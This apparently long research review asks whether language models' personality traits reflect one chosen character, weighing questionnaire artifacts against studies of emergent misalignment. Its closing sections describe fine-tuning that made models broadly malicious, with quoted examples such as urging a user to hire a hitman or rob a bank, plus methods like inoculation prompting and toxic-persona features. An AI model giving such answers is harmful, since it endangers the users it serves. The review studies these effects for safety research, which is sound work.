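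Some of the contrast has more ordinary causes. Sheldon Cooper and a kindly grandmother differ much more than two companies' default assistants do, and correlations rise when the cases differ more. The character description also stayed in the prompt for every test, so the model could draw on it each time. When that description listed the traits outright, the model's self-ratings correlated at .95 with the public's ratings of the same figures. The correlation was about .30 when the model was given only lines of dialogue.

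The kind of behaviour also differed. The open questions asked each simulated person to recount what it had done, which is still self-description, whereas Contreras's raters judged replies to ordinary requests. A simulated person could describe its own bravery consistently in all three tests and still give in when a user pushed back. Zhang and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2025), who found that stable self-reports did not reliably predict what models did.

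### When a role moves the traits

A prompt can change the traits a model expresses without mentioning any traits. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* combined three roles (a casual chat partner, and a salesperson and a customer in an electronics shop) with six personality instructions and three styles. GPT-5.2 produced 20 English and 20 Japanese dialogues for each of the 54 combinations. Another model rated the Big Five traits the speaker expressed.

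With no personality instruction, the roles of television buyer and seller both raised conscientiousness and lowered openness compared with casual chat. A single change to the prompt moved both traits in the directions one would expect of people in those roles, as character selection predicts. A model with separate dispositions would also shift this way if it adjusted each trait to suit a shop, since a salesperson has a job to finish and little reason to explore ideas.

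The traits differed greatly in how far they followed their own instruction. The table gives the share of variance in three of the traits that came from asking for a high level of that trait, from the role, and from the two in combination:

| Trait | Instruction | Role | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% |
| Neuroticism | 93% | Not dominant | Not dominant |

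The assigned role affected openness scores more than an instruction to be open did. Extraversion is the clearest case of the two influences adding together, because the instruction had about the same effect in every role. Neuroticism scores barely changed with the role, so neuroticism seems the most separable from it of the traits in this study. However, the instruction's effect on neuroticism may be large partly because the model is calm by default, which leaves an anxious prompt a lot of room to raise the score.

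The salesperson role also reduced the differences between personalities, bringing the overall profiles close together for every instruction except neuroticism. This result fits the idea that the instruction and the role both contribute to a single choice of character, since a strong role should then leave the instruction with less influence. But the experiment raised only one trait at a time and never asked for a neurotic, open salesperson or a calm, closed one, so it can't show whether it is hard to set two traits in opposite directions.

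### Do the answers have a human structure?

Human answers to a Big Five questionnaire fall into five groups of correlated items. If models learned their characters from text about people, their answers might be expected to do the same. When Peereboom and colleagues sampled a single model repeatedly, they found too little correlation to justify looking for factors in the dark traits. Contreras also cites Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave a Big Five questionnaire to three models and could not find the usual groups of related items, and Wang and colleagues (2025), who could not recover the five factors from models' answers.

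These failures don't favour either theory, because repeated samples of one default Assistant may contain almost no variation in character. But they do undermine the practice of adding up a model's answers to a human questionnaire and treating the total as a measure of the trait the questionnaire was designed to measure in people.

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, deliberately tried to reproduce the human trait structure in a language model. They calculated five factor scores for each of 15,775 people from their answers to a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They then trained a small add-on that takes a score for each of the five traits and adjusts the model's internal processing so that its answers resemble those of a person with those scores. The original model's parameters don't change. To create a population, they drew new sets of five scores with the same covariances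 as in the human data and had the model answer as each invented person.

They compared this with describing the same five scores in an ordinary prompt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the similarity between its factors and the human ones was as follows, again out of 1:

| How the model learned the traits | 20 items held back from training | 60 items from another questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
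| No information about traits | .28 | .23 |
| Description in the prompt | .46 to .50 | .61 to .63 |
| Trained numerical inputs | .84 to .86 | .79 to .80 |

Two random halves of the human sample reached .99 and .98. The trained version reached most of that level, and the prompted version roughly half.

The prompted condition is more relevant here than the trained one. Its prompts asked for realistic mixtures of traits, such as high extraversion with low conscientiousness, and the answers did not separate cleanly by trait. This could be because the model picks the nearest familiar character, or because a model with 1.5 billion parameters struggles to follow five instructions at once. Results from a much larger model would help distinguish these explanations, since it should follow instructions better but would still pick the nearest familiar character if the first explanation is right.

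The trained version shows that a language model can be fitted with five continuous controls and give mostly appropriate answers to questions it wasn't trained on. This is evidence that a model can have separable traits, but weaker evidence that it had them before training, because training added new parameters as well as new inputs. The correlations between the five traits are not a finding, because Milano and Marocco put the human correlations in when they drew the profiles.

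To check against this circularity, they gave the invented people questionnaires about grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, none of which had appeared in training. They then calculated how much each Big Five trait contributed to each score after accounting for the other four. In all ten trained versions of the two models, conscientiousness contributed most to grit and extraversion contributed most to leadership, as in human studies. The expected trait contributed most to procrastination in six versions and to self-esteem in five. A single control running from good to bad could not have produced the results for grit and leadership.

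Desirable traits still correlated more strongly in the invented population than they do in people. Openness and grit, for example, had a correlation of .37, compared with .08 in people. This might be a property of the model's characters or a bias towards flattering answers, which the next section considers.

### Does one model's profile resemble a character?

Another approach is to test whether a single model's traits fit together as a character's would. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as orderly–chaotic. They compared these self-ratings with the same public ratings of 2,000 fictional characters that Geng and colleagues used.

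The correlations among those 2,000 characters let the researchers predict any one trait from the rest. For example, reserved characters are usually introverted. For each model, the researchers predicted every self-rating from the other 463, then correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. A high correlation means that the model's traits go together as they do in fiction. Each correlation is calculated across the 464 traits of one model, so it measures how consistent a single profile is, not whether two traits rise and fall together across models.

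Closed models from developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic matched the fictional pattern closely. GPT-5's nearest neighbours were Data from *Star Trek* and Janet from *The Good Place*, both artificial helpers. Openly available models had noisier profiles, some of them contradictory. Llama 4's most prominent traits, for example, included respectful and kind but also traitorous and ferocious.

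Each rating came from a separate conversation, so a model could not keep its profile consistent by looking back at its earlier answers. That makes the coherence of the closed models more impressive, and it fits the view that they enact much the same Assistant each time. But a developer who trained kindness, loyalty and competence one by one, each to a high level, would also produce a model with a profile like that of a fictional hero such as Data, because both have good traits. A coherent profile is therefore good evidence of a recognisable character, but not of how the model acquired it.

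The gap between closed and open models may also be smaller than it looks. Prama and colleagues give two accounts of the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. When they describe the data, it is 1.0 for every model, but when they report results, it is zero for the closed models. If zero is right, the closed models gave their most likely answer every time, while the open ones may have answered partly at random, with only one attempt per trait. Some of the noise would then come from the settings.

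Prama and colleagues reach a similar conclusion to Contreras when they compare trait scores with behaviour. The models' answers described them as precise, kind and obedient, but Prama and colleagues cite evidence that models invent facts, flatter users and sometimes disregard instructions when they act as agents. A profile can therefore resemble a well-drawn character and still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

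### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured correlations between traits within a fixed character, although strict selection makes its clearest prediction about them. Contreras collected answers in separate conversations, which removed any link between them. Serapio-García and colleagues scored each item on its own and kept one result per prompt, and Zhang and colleagues reduced each simulated person to a single score for each trait and method. In Milano and Marocco's model, two answers from the same invented person are independent once the five numbers are set, so the method assumes the independence that strict selection predicts.

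The dialogues about televisions come closest to what a test would need. Each of the 54 combinations of role, personality and style has 20 dialogues under the same prompt, each scored on all five traits. The published analysis treats the differences among those 20 as noise. A reanalysis could test whether, among 20 salespeople with identical instructions, the more agreeable ones were also more conscientious. Twenty dialogues are too few for a single combination, but pooling the differences within all 54 would give more than a thousand dialogues in each language.

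## Could the correlations come from the test rather than the model?

Even if a reanalysis of the television dialogues found two traits correlated under identical instructions, the correlation might not come from the model that spoke. The same judge model rated all five traits from each dialogue, and it may have scored some dialogues more favorably overall. Questionnaires can also create correlations through the wording of their statements or the way a model uses the answer scale. All of these effects can occur without a model choosing among characters.

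### Giving the approved answer

People filling in a personality questionnaire tend to present themselves well, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Most people approve of honesty, warmth and caution, so a respondent who exaggerates one will probably exaggerate all three. This creates a correlation only if some respondents exaggerate more than others. Adding 20 points to every model's scores would not change the correlations. Suppose instead that models' true levels of honesty and warmth are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 6, and that each model inflates both scores by the same amount, which varies across models with a standard deviation of 8. The two scores would then correlate at .64.

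Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found this tendency in models that are now long out of date. They gave the models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. When they increased the number from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores moved by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations, towards lower neuroticism and higher scores on the other four traits. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as asking five questions at once. All five traits therefore moved together, although no prompt described a character.

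Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to design a questionnaire that would keep models from choosing answers because they look good. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, and was told to answer honestly in one condition and to make a really good impression in the other. In one format, the model rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the other, the researchers put the same statements into 30 pairs, and the model chose which statement in each pair described it better and by how much. The statements in a pair concerned different traits but were almost equally desirable, as rated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure".

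When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. The pairs were somewhat worse at recovering the profiles the researchers had assigned, though for most models the scores still correlated with those profiles at .50 or more. That loss may be partly due to having 30 answers to analyse instead of 60.

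This doesn't show whether the original shifts were flattery or a change of character. In each of the 30 pairs, both statements lean towards the desirable end of their traits or both towards the undesirable end. If a prompt replaced a mediocre character with a saintly one, "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" would both become truer, and the choice between them might stay the same. Forced choice therefore hides a general difference between good and bad characters along with the flattery. It also couldn't show why openness and grit correlated so strongly in Milano and Marocco's invented population, because the correlation would probably shrink whether it came from flattering answers or from the characters.

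Traits that don't follow social approval are more informative. If models differ only in how good they try to look, a trait that nobody approves or disapproves of should correlate with nothing. Character selection allows neutral traits to correlate with others, and allows desirable traits to rise with undesirable ones. The made-up word that raised one model's Dark Triad scores also raised its extraversion, which Okada and colleagues count as desirable. A model that was only trying to look bad should have scored lower on extraversion. The increase is consistent with character selection, since the outgoing manipulator is a familiar character.

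### Scales that share content

Two scales may correlate because some of their items overlap in content. "I keep my promises" could belong on a scale for honesty or one for conscientiousness. If two ten-item scales share two items, and no other items are correlated, the total scores correlate at .20. Items that are similar but not identical can also raise the correlation. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) warns that similar wording may produce similar answers even when two scales measure different things.

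Arnulf and colleagues (2014), as reported in *semanticfa* (2026), measured how similar in meaning the items of workplace surveys were. Across three samples, that similarity explained 47% to 79% of the variance in the correlations between people's answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared items within and between scales and found that established questionnaires tend to use similar wording within each trait. A model that gave similar answers to similar sentences could therefore produce a clear factor for each trait without having the traits.

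A researcher can check for this by replacing the overlapping items and seeing whether the correlation falls. If the correlation comes from a character, it should remain, because characters link things with no content in common, such as old bird names and the number of US states.

### One impression behind every rating

Rating behaviour avoids some of the problems with questionnaires but requires a judge. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a judge's general opinion of a person influences every specific rating. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, Thorndike reported that one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence correlated at .51 with the ratings for physique, .58 with those for leadership and .64 with those for character. It seems unlikely that intelligence and physique were really so closely related.

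Good qualities can really go together, so high correlations alone don't prove a halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore estimated how much a judge's ratings still varied together after accounting for the quality of each piece of work. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills. The leftover correlation averaged .26 and ranged from .15 to .49 between judges. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, their median leftover correlation fell from .31 to .16. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that models were more prone to halo than trained people. Writing skills aren't personality traits, so these figures are only a rough guide to what happens when a model rates honesty and warmth.

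Asking about one trait at a time is a sensible precaution, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) made it the standard procedure. But a judge who rates only honesty can still give a reply a higher score because it is warm. Contreras found that human and model judges agree, but that can't rule this out, since the same warmth could raise all their scores.

The better check is to take the two ratings from different replies by the same character. The correlation should remain if it came from the character, but not if it came from a judge's opinion of one particular reply.

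### Agreeing with everything

Some respondents agree with most statements regardless of content, a habit called acquiescence. Let θ be a respondent's level on a trait and *b* its tendency to give high answers, and ignore random noise. The average answer to ordinary items is then θ + *b*. On reversed items, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism, a higher trait level lowers the answer but *b* still raises it, so after the scorer flips these answers their average is θ − *b*. If a share *p* of the items are reversed, the scale score is:

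score = θ + (1 − 2*p*)*b*

If *b* is the same on both scales and unrelated to either trait, the covariance between the scores is:

Cov(score₁, score₂) = Cov(θ₁, θ₂) + (1 − 2*p*₁)(1 − 2*p*₂) Var(*b*)

The second term comes entirely from the answering habit. It is zero if half of the items on either scale are reversed, and negative if one scale has mostly ordinary items and the other mostly reversed ones.

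The same algebra provides a test. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" should agree less with "I keep my cool". If they differ mainly in their answering habit, they should agree more with both. Meyer and colleagues applied this test to 56 models and 20,993 people, using a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. Average answers to ordinary and reversed items correlated at between −.69 and −.82 in people, depending on the trait, and at between +.61 and +.81 in the models. The models' correlations stayed positive after excluding five models that gave the same number to every item.

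Meyer and colleagues estimate that answering habits account for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. If the share were 85%, scores on two unrelated traits would correlate at .85 when neither scale had reversed items, and at −.67 when one scale had 20% reversed items and the other 80%. A researcher could therefore make two unrelated traits look positively or negatively related just by rewording the items.

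Models don't necessarily share the human habit of saying yes. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that models agreed too readily, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that five models leaned towards "no" in English, in most cases even when "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. This variation makes correlations across models especially unreliable, because the second term in the formula depends on how much the habit varies between respondents, not on its direction.

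Answering habits are a serious objection to questionnaire studies that compare ordinary versions of different models. They matter less when one model plays very different characters. If the variance of the traits were ten times as large and the habit stayed the same, the habit's share of the variance would fall from 85% to about 36%. Acquiescence also can't explain a character who agrees with "I deceive people" and disagrees with "I tell the truth", a contrast that character selection predicts.

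### Beliefs about which traits go together

People have an implicit personality theory, a set of beliefs about which traits go together. For example, someone who learns that a colleague is kind may assume that the colleague is also honest. Passini and Norman (1966), in *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?*, showed how much these beliefs can contribute to ratings. They asked students who had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room, without speaking, to rate one another on 20 scales. The ratings still produced much the same five factors as ratings by people who knew each other well.

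This shows that beliefs are enough to produce the familiar factors, but the factors could still be real, since the students' beliefs may have been accurate. Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade went further, claiming that such correlations mostly reflect similarity of meaning between trait words. They reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. According to Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, the pattern of correlations in the later ratings correlated .75 on average with the words' similarity in meaning, while the pattern in the recorded behaviour correlated only .26 with it.

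One of their examples came from a study of 30 boys at a summer camp. In the day-to-day records, boys who talked a lot at the table were hardly more likely than others to express delight or disapproval loudly (a correlation of .08). In the later ratings, the same two behaviours correlated at .92. Shweder and D'Andrade concluded that observers had inferred the link from what the descriptions meant.

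Jack Block and colleagues replied in 1979 that counting simple acts is a poor way to measure complex qualities. Romer and Revelle explained that the counts could go wrong because observers often recorded only the label that fitted an act best, so an act recorded as "advise" could not also count as "suggest". If eight people each showed a different one of eight behaviours, this method would give a correlation of −.14 between any two behaviours, however similar they were.

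To test their explanation, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 short descriptions of invented people. Four students picked one label for each description, and four rated each description on all eight labels. Everyone then rated the people from memory. With single labels, the correlations between labels in the first stage only partly matched those from memory (r = .45), which reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's result. With full ratings, the match was much closer (r = .91), leaving little for distorted memory to explain.

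The experiment shows that the recording method could have caused the mismatch, but it doesn't show which real behaviours occur together. The descriptions already used trait words, as in "Rick was self-confident at the meeting", so similarity of meaning was built into them. Semin and Greenslade, in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, argue that similarity of meaning doesn't affect verbs for specific behaviour the way it affects trait adjectives. If they are right, asking a judge whether a reply admitted a mistake is safer than asking whether it was honest.

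### When the beliefs are the model's own

For language models, implicit personality theory only partly competes with character selection as an explanation. A novelist who wrongly believes that scientists are absent-minded might write every scientist that way. The correlation would then hold in the novels, though not in real life, and a reader who shares the belief would describe the characters correctly. A model that learned such beliefs from text could write its characters in the same way. The correlation between two traits would then be real in the model's behaviour, even if it never held for people.

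Models have plenty of opportunity to learn these beliefs from text. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found that numerical representations of the wording of survey items recovered the dimensions of human values about as well as people's answers did. Geng and colleagues' comparison with fictional characters also supports this. Beliefs learned from text could explain why a character library contains more honest, warm characters than honest, cold ones, and could also explain why separate dispositions became linked during training.

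Beliefs about which traits go together are a rival explanation for the correlations only when they affect the judge's scores. For example, a judge might give a friendly reply about a recipe a high honesty score despite finding no evidence about honesty. Hunter and colleagues guard against this by first checking for evidence. Using the same model to play the characters and judge them is also risky, because its beliefs would then affect both the replies and the scores.

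### A design that separates the explanations

Romer and Revelle described an ideal study in which each observer would watch for only one kind of behaviour, and admitted it was perhaps utopian. Such a study would be easy to run with language models, and branching a conversation lets each rating come from a separate reply.

Suppose researchers generate 200 long opening conversations from one system prompt that leaves the character fairly open, then make several copies of each. In one copy, the user asks whether the model's earlier calculation was reliable, when the information available to the model shows that it was not. The honesty score depends on whether the model admits this, not on a judge's impression. In another copy, the user mentions failing an exam, and a judge who sees only the model's reply rates its warmth. Other copies contain ordinary questionnaires for both traits, or a single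 reply that one judge rates for both.

The design also needs a trait that is neither good nor bad. Before the study, the researchers could train the model on documents about invented characters, in which the honest ones like Renaissance art and the dishonest ones like Dutch art. Another copy of each opening would then ask about art. The table shows where each explanation, acting alone, predicts a correlation:

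| Explanation | Honesty and warmth questionnaires | One judge rates both in one reply | Admitted mistakes and warmth, separate copies | Admitted mistakes and taste in art, separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with everything | Yes, unless half the items are reversed | No | No | No |
| Overlapping items | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judge's halo or beliefs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trying to look good | Yes | Yes | Yes, if some openings seem more like tests | No |
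| Choice of character | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate, unlinked dispositions | No | No | No | No |

The researchers should also measure each trait twice, in separate copies, to find out how high a correlation the noise allows. If the model were choosing only between the decent and crooked characters, honesty and warmth would correlate that highly. If the original correlation came from a judge's halo effect, the two honesty scores could still agree while the correlation between honesty and warmth fell to zero. If even the two honesty scores disagreed, the openings probably produced too little variation in honesty to test anything.

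Two hundred openings would be enough to detect a fairly weak link, since a correlation of .20 would have a 95% confidence interval from about .06 to .33. If one copy's preference for Renaissance art predicted that another copy would admit a mistake, the four testing effects could not easily explain the link. The openings might have brought out different characters, or training might have linked an honest disposition directly to a taste in art. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change either the disposition or the taste and see whether the other changed too.

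## Why does training in one bad behaviour change many others?

Training a model in one bad habit can change the rest of its behaviour, which would not happen if honesty, caution and goodwill were fully separate dispositions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Models trained this way have told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills, and a user who was tired of their husband to hire a hitman.

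A judge model rated 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to selected questions as misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or malicious. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and it is an extreme case of spillover.

"Emergent Misalignment" compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its training examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. None of these three became broadly misaligned in the same way.

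### The intent behind the code

The third comparison matters most for character selection, because the code was the same in both cases. In Marks and colleagues' Bayesian account, only the unrequested flaws make a malicious character more probable. Betley and colleagues similarly suggest that the misalignment comes from the intent the Assistant appears to have in the training examples.

This rules out insecure code alone as the cause. The cause could still be a single disposition to harm users, which training on insecure code would strengthen only when users hadn't asked for the flaws.

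Another of their experiments used training data with almost no content. They told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 results. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The copy became misaligned, but mostly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

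Format also mattered for models trained on insecure code. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers laid out as Python code, misalignment increased, even in models that had seemed unaffected. If training had simply replaced the Assistant with a malicious character, the misalignment should have appeared whatever the format.

The model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. Each kind of training changed one trait much more than the other, so willingness to help with harm and malice towards the user are at least partly separate. This is another difficulty for selection. Selection can accommodate it if the library contains both an obliging assistant with no scruples and a malicious one that still refuses openly harmful requests, but the second is an odd character and looks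 more like the old Assistant with one part changed.

### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea behind the third comparison into a general method. They add a system prompt that elicits the unwanted trait to each training example, then remove it when they test the model. When they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. Telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error also worked, but a similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not.

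Selection explains this as before, since a helpful character told to act maliciously might write the same code. But the method also works on habits that have little to do with character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. The model could therefore learn either habit without the other.

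Tan and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the model choosing a character. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish in the answer is less surprising, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish in general. The same reasoning would apply if malice were a separate disposition.

A follow-up experiment did use named characters. The researchers first taught a small Qwen model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on capitalised Spanish with one of the two names in the prompt. "You are Bob" was about as effective at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish as a direct instruction to speak it had been. "You are Alice" was less effective at preventing it from learning to write in capitals. A character's name can therefore work in place of an instruction that names the trait, though not reliably. Because each character had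 only one distinctive trait, the experiment couldn't show whether a name would have this effect on several traits at once.

Inoculated models could still give misaligned answers when a short system prompt mentioned code security. Tan and colleagues give the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. They saw a similar pattern in models trained on data in which users asked for insecure code. This complicates the simple Bayesian account, in which requested flaws leave the library unchanged. The training may instead have tied malicious behaviour to particular contexts, so ordinary test questions don't reveal it.

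### Wide effects from harmless training

Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while training on popular tastes had no such effect. Putting the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt before the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment.

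Tan and colleagues think the model somehow associated the strange tastes with malice. Alternatively, it may have learned to play a contrarian who prefers whatever most people dislike and would also say outrageous things on other subjects. Both explanations rely on an association between kinds of people and kinds of taste. On the character selection view, models learn such associations from text. It is hard to see why a separate disposition to harm users would be affected by a question about music.

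The model that learned archaic bird names, then said that the United States had 38 states, is a clearer example. Neither behaviour is good or bad, so a tendency towards harm can't explain them. A 19th-century character can, but the model might have learned only that the text was old and adjusted its facts to the date. To support the idea of a whole character, the model would also have to show the manners and opinions of the period, including some that the date alone wouldn't make likely.

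*Consciousness Cluster* reports that when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious, its preferences on other matters also changed. The researchers propose that a group of opinions and preferences tends to accompany the claim. Other models changed in the same directions, but less. Telling the original GPT-4.1 in a system prompt to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects than fine-tuning, mostly in the same directions. This fits the prediction that different ways of bringing out the same character produce similar spillover, if the prompt brought out that character more often or more fully than fine-tuning did.

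But the preferences could also follow by ordinary reasoning from the model's claim to be conscious. A model that already thinks conscious beings deserve moral consideration might object to being treated as a mere tool once it describes itself as conscious. It would have changed one belief about itself and kept its values. Researchers could check this by asking the original model how a conscious AI should be treated. If its answers matched the new preferences, there would be little reason to think training had selected a different character.

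### What changes inside the model

These explanations are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, so researchers have looked for what fine-tuning changes in the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, or on insecure code. Each kind of training made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

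To compare the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and only a few are active at a time. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the relevant features to have formed during pre-training. From about 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

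One feature had a stronger effect than the rest. In pre-training text it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include German airmen joking about firing on a crowd and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. In chats, the feature was most active on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new character.

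Raising the feature's activity in the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Lowering it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The misalignment almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code, but more of it remained in the one trained on bad legal advice. The feature's activity distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, which was too few for any misalignment to show up on the test questions.

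This is some of the strongest evidence for character selection, because the feature responds to a kind of speaker rather than to faulty code or bad car advice, and changing it changes what the model does. However, the autoencoder learned its features from pre-training text, so it was likely to represent any change in terms of things found in that text. If fine-tuning also created something new, this method could have missed it.

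Reinforcement learning gives another reason to think that the pattern existed before the bad training. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, without showing it any examples of them. The model became misaligned, even though a reward carries far less information than a written answer. Its reasoning sometimes included mentions of playing a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four openly available models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the claim that the features come from characters in text, although we would also expect a feature for harm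 in general to be connected with stories about villains.

### The weakened Assistant

Fine-tuning also reduces the activity of some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the important ones were related to explaining things or giving advice. The feature that fell most had been strongly active at the marker that begins each of the Assistant's replies. Raising its activity brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%, with almost no incoherent answers.

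Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to misalign the original model when the researchers lowered them. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the helpful ones protect against it.

Two kinds of feature with different jobs might suggest separate mechanisms. But a single choice among characters would produce the same asymmetry if most alternatives to the Assistant are harmless. In this invented example, steering changes only the Assistant's share, and the other characters divide what remains in their existing proportions:

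| Character | Original model | Original, Assistant lowered | Misaligned model | Misaligned, Assistant raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 90% | 10% | 20% | 99% |
| Malicious | 1% | 9% | 70% | 0.9% |
| Others, mostly harmless | 9% | 81% | 10% | 0.1% |

Raising the Assistant's share nearly eliminates the malicious character, but lowering it mostly increases the share of harmless characters. Consistent with this, when the researchers lowered the feature most closely tied to the Assistant, another model described the answers as creative and whimsical, not malicious.

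Further training can also restore good behaviour. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the insecure-code model's misalignment by retraining it on either about 120 examples of secure code or a similar amount of good health advice. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore undo the broad change while leaving some of the narrow habit.

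*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment leaves a stable signature inside the network.

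### More than one villain

Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful training produce different mixtures of faults, which would be unexpected if the library of characters held only a good Assistant and a bad one. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control or violating someone's privacy, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on subtle errors recommended illegal acts less often than models trained on obvious ones.

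The ten features also had different effects. Raising the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas raising a feature related to sarcasm and satire could cause them. Several others concerned sarcasm too. No single feature reproduced the faults of any of the fine-tuned models.

Breaking the law and getting facts wrong are therefore causally separable to some degree. Character selection can explain this if there are more characters to select from, including a criminal and a joker, and the training made both more likely. But a model with a few separate harmful dispositions would show the same pattern, and calling a feature a persona doesn't show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

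*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers that a model wrote while playing a character. The character was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and the questions were ordinary ones about health, careers and cars. The evil answers made the models far more misaligned, whereas Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice had almost no such effect. The incorrect advice did lower the models' scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers barely changed those scores.

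Malice and knowledge are therefore separable in these models. Small models may have learned wrong advice as a set of errors, while the much larger GPT-4o may have learned something about who would give it. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether the models selected a character, because the evil answers were openly malicious, and it is much less surprising for malice to spread from malicious advice than from code. The evil character also appeared less strongly in new subjects than the other two did.

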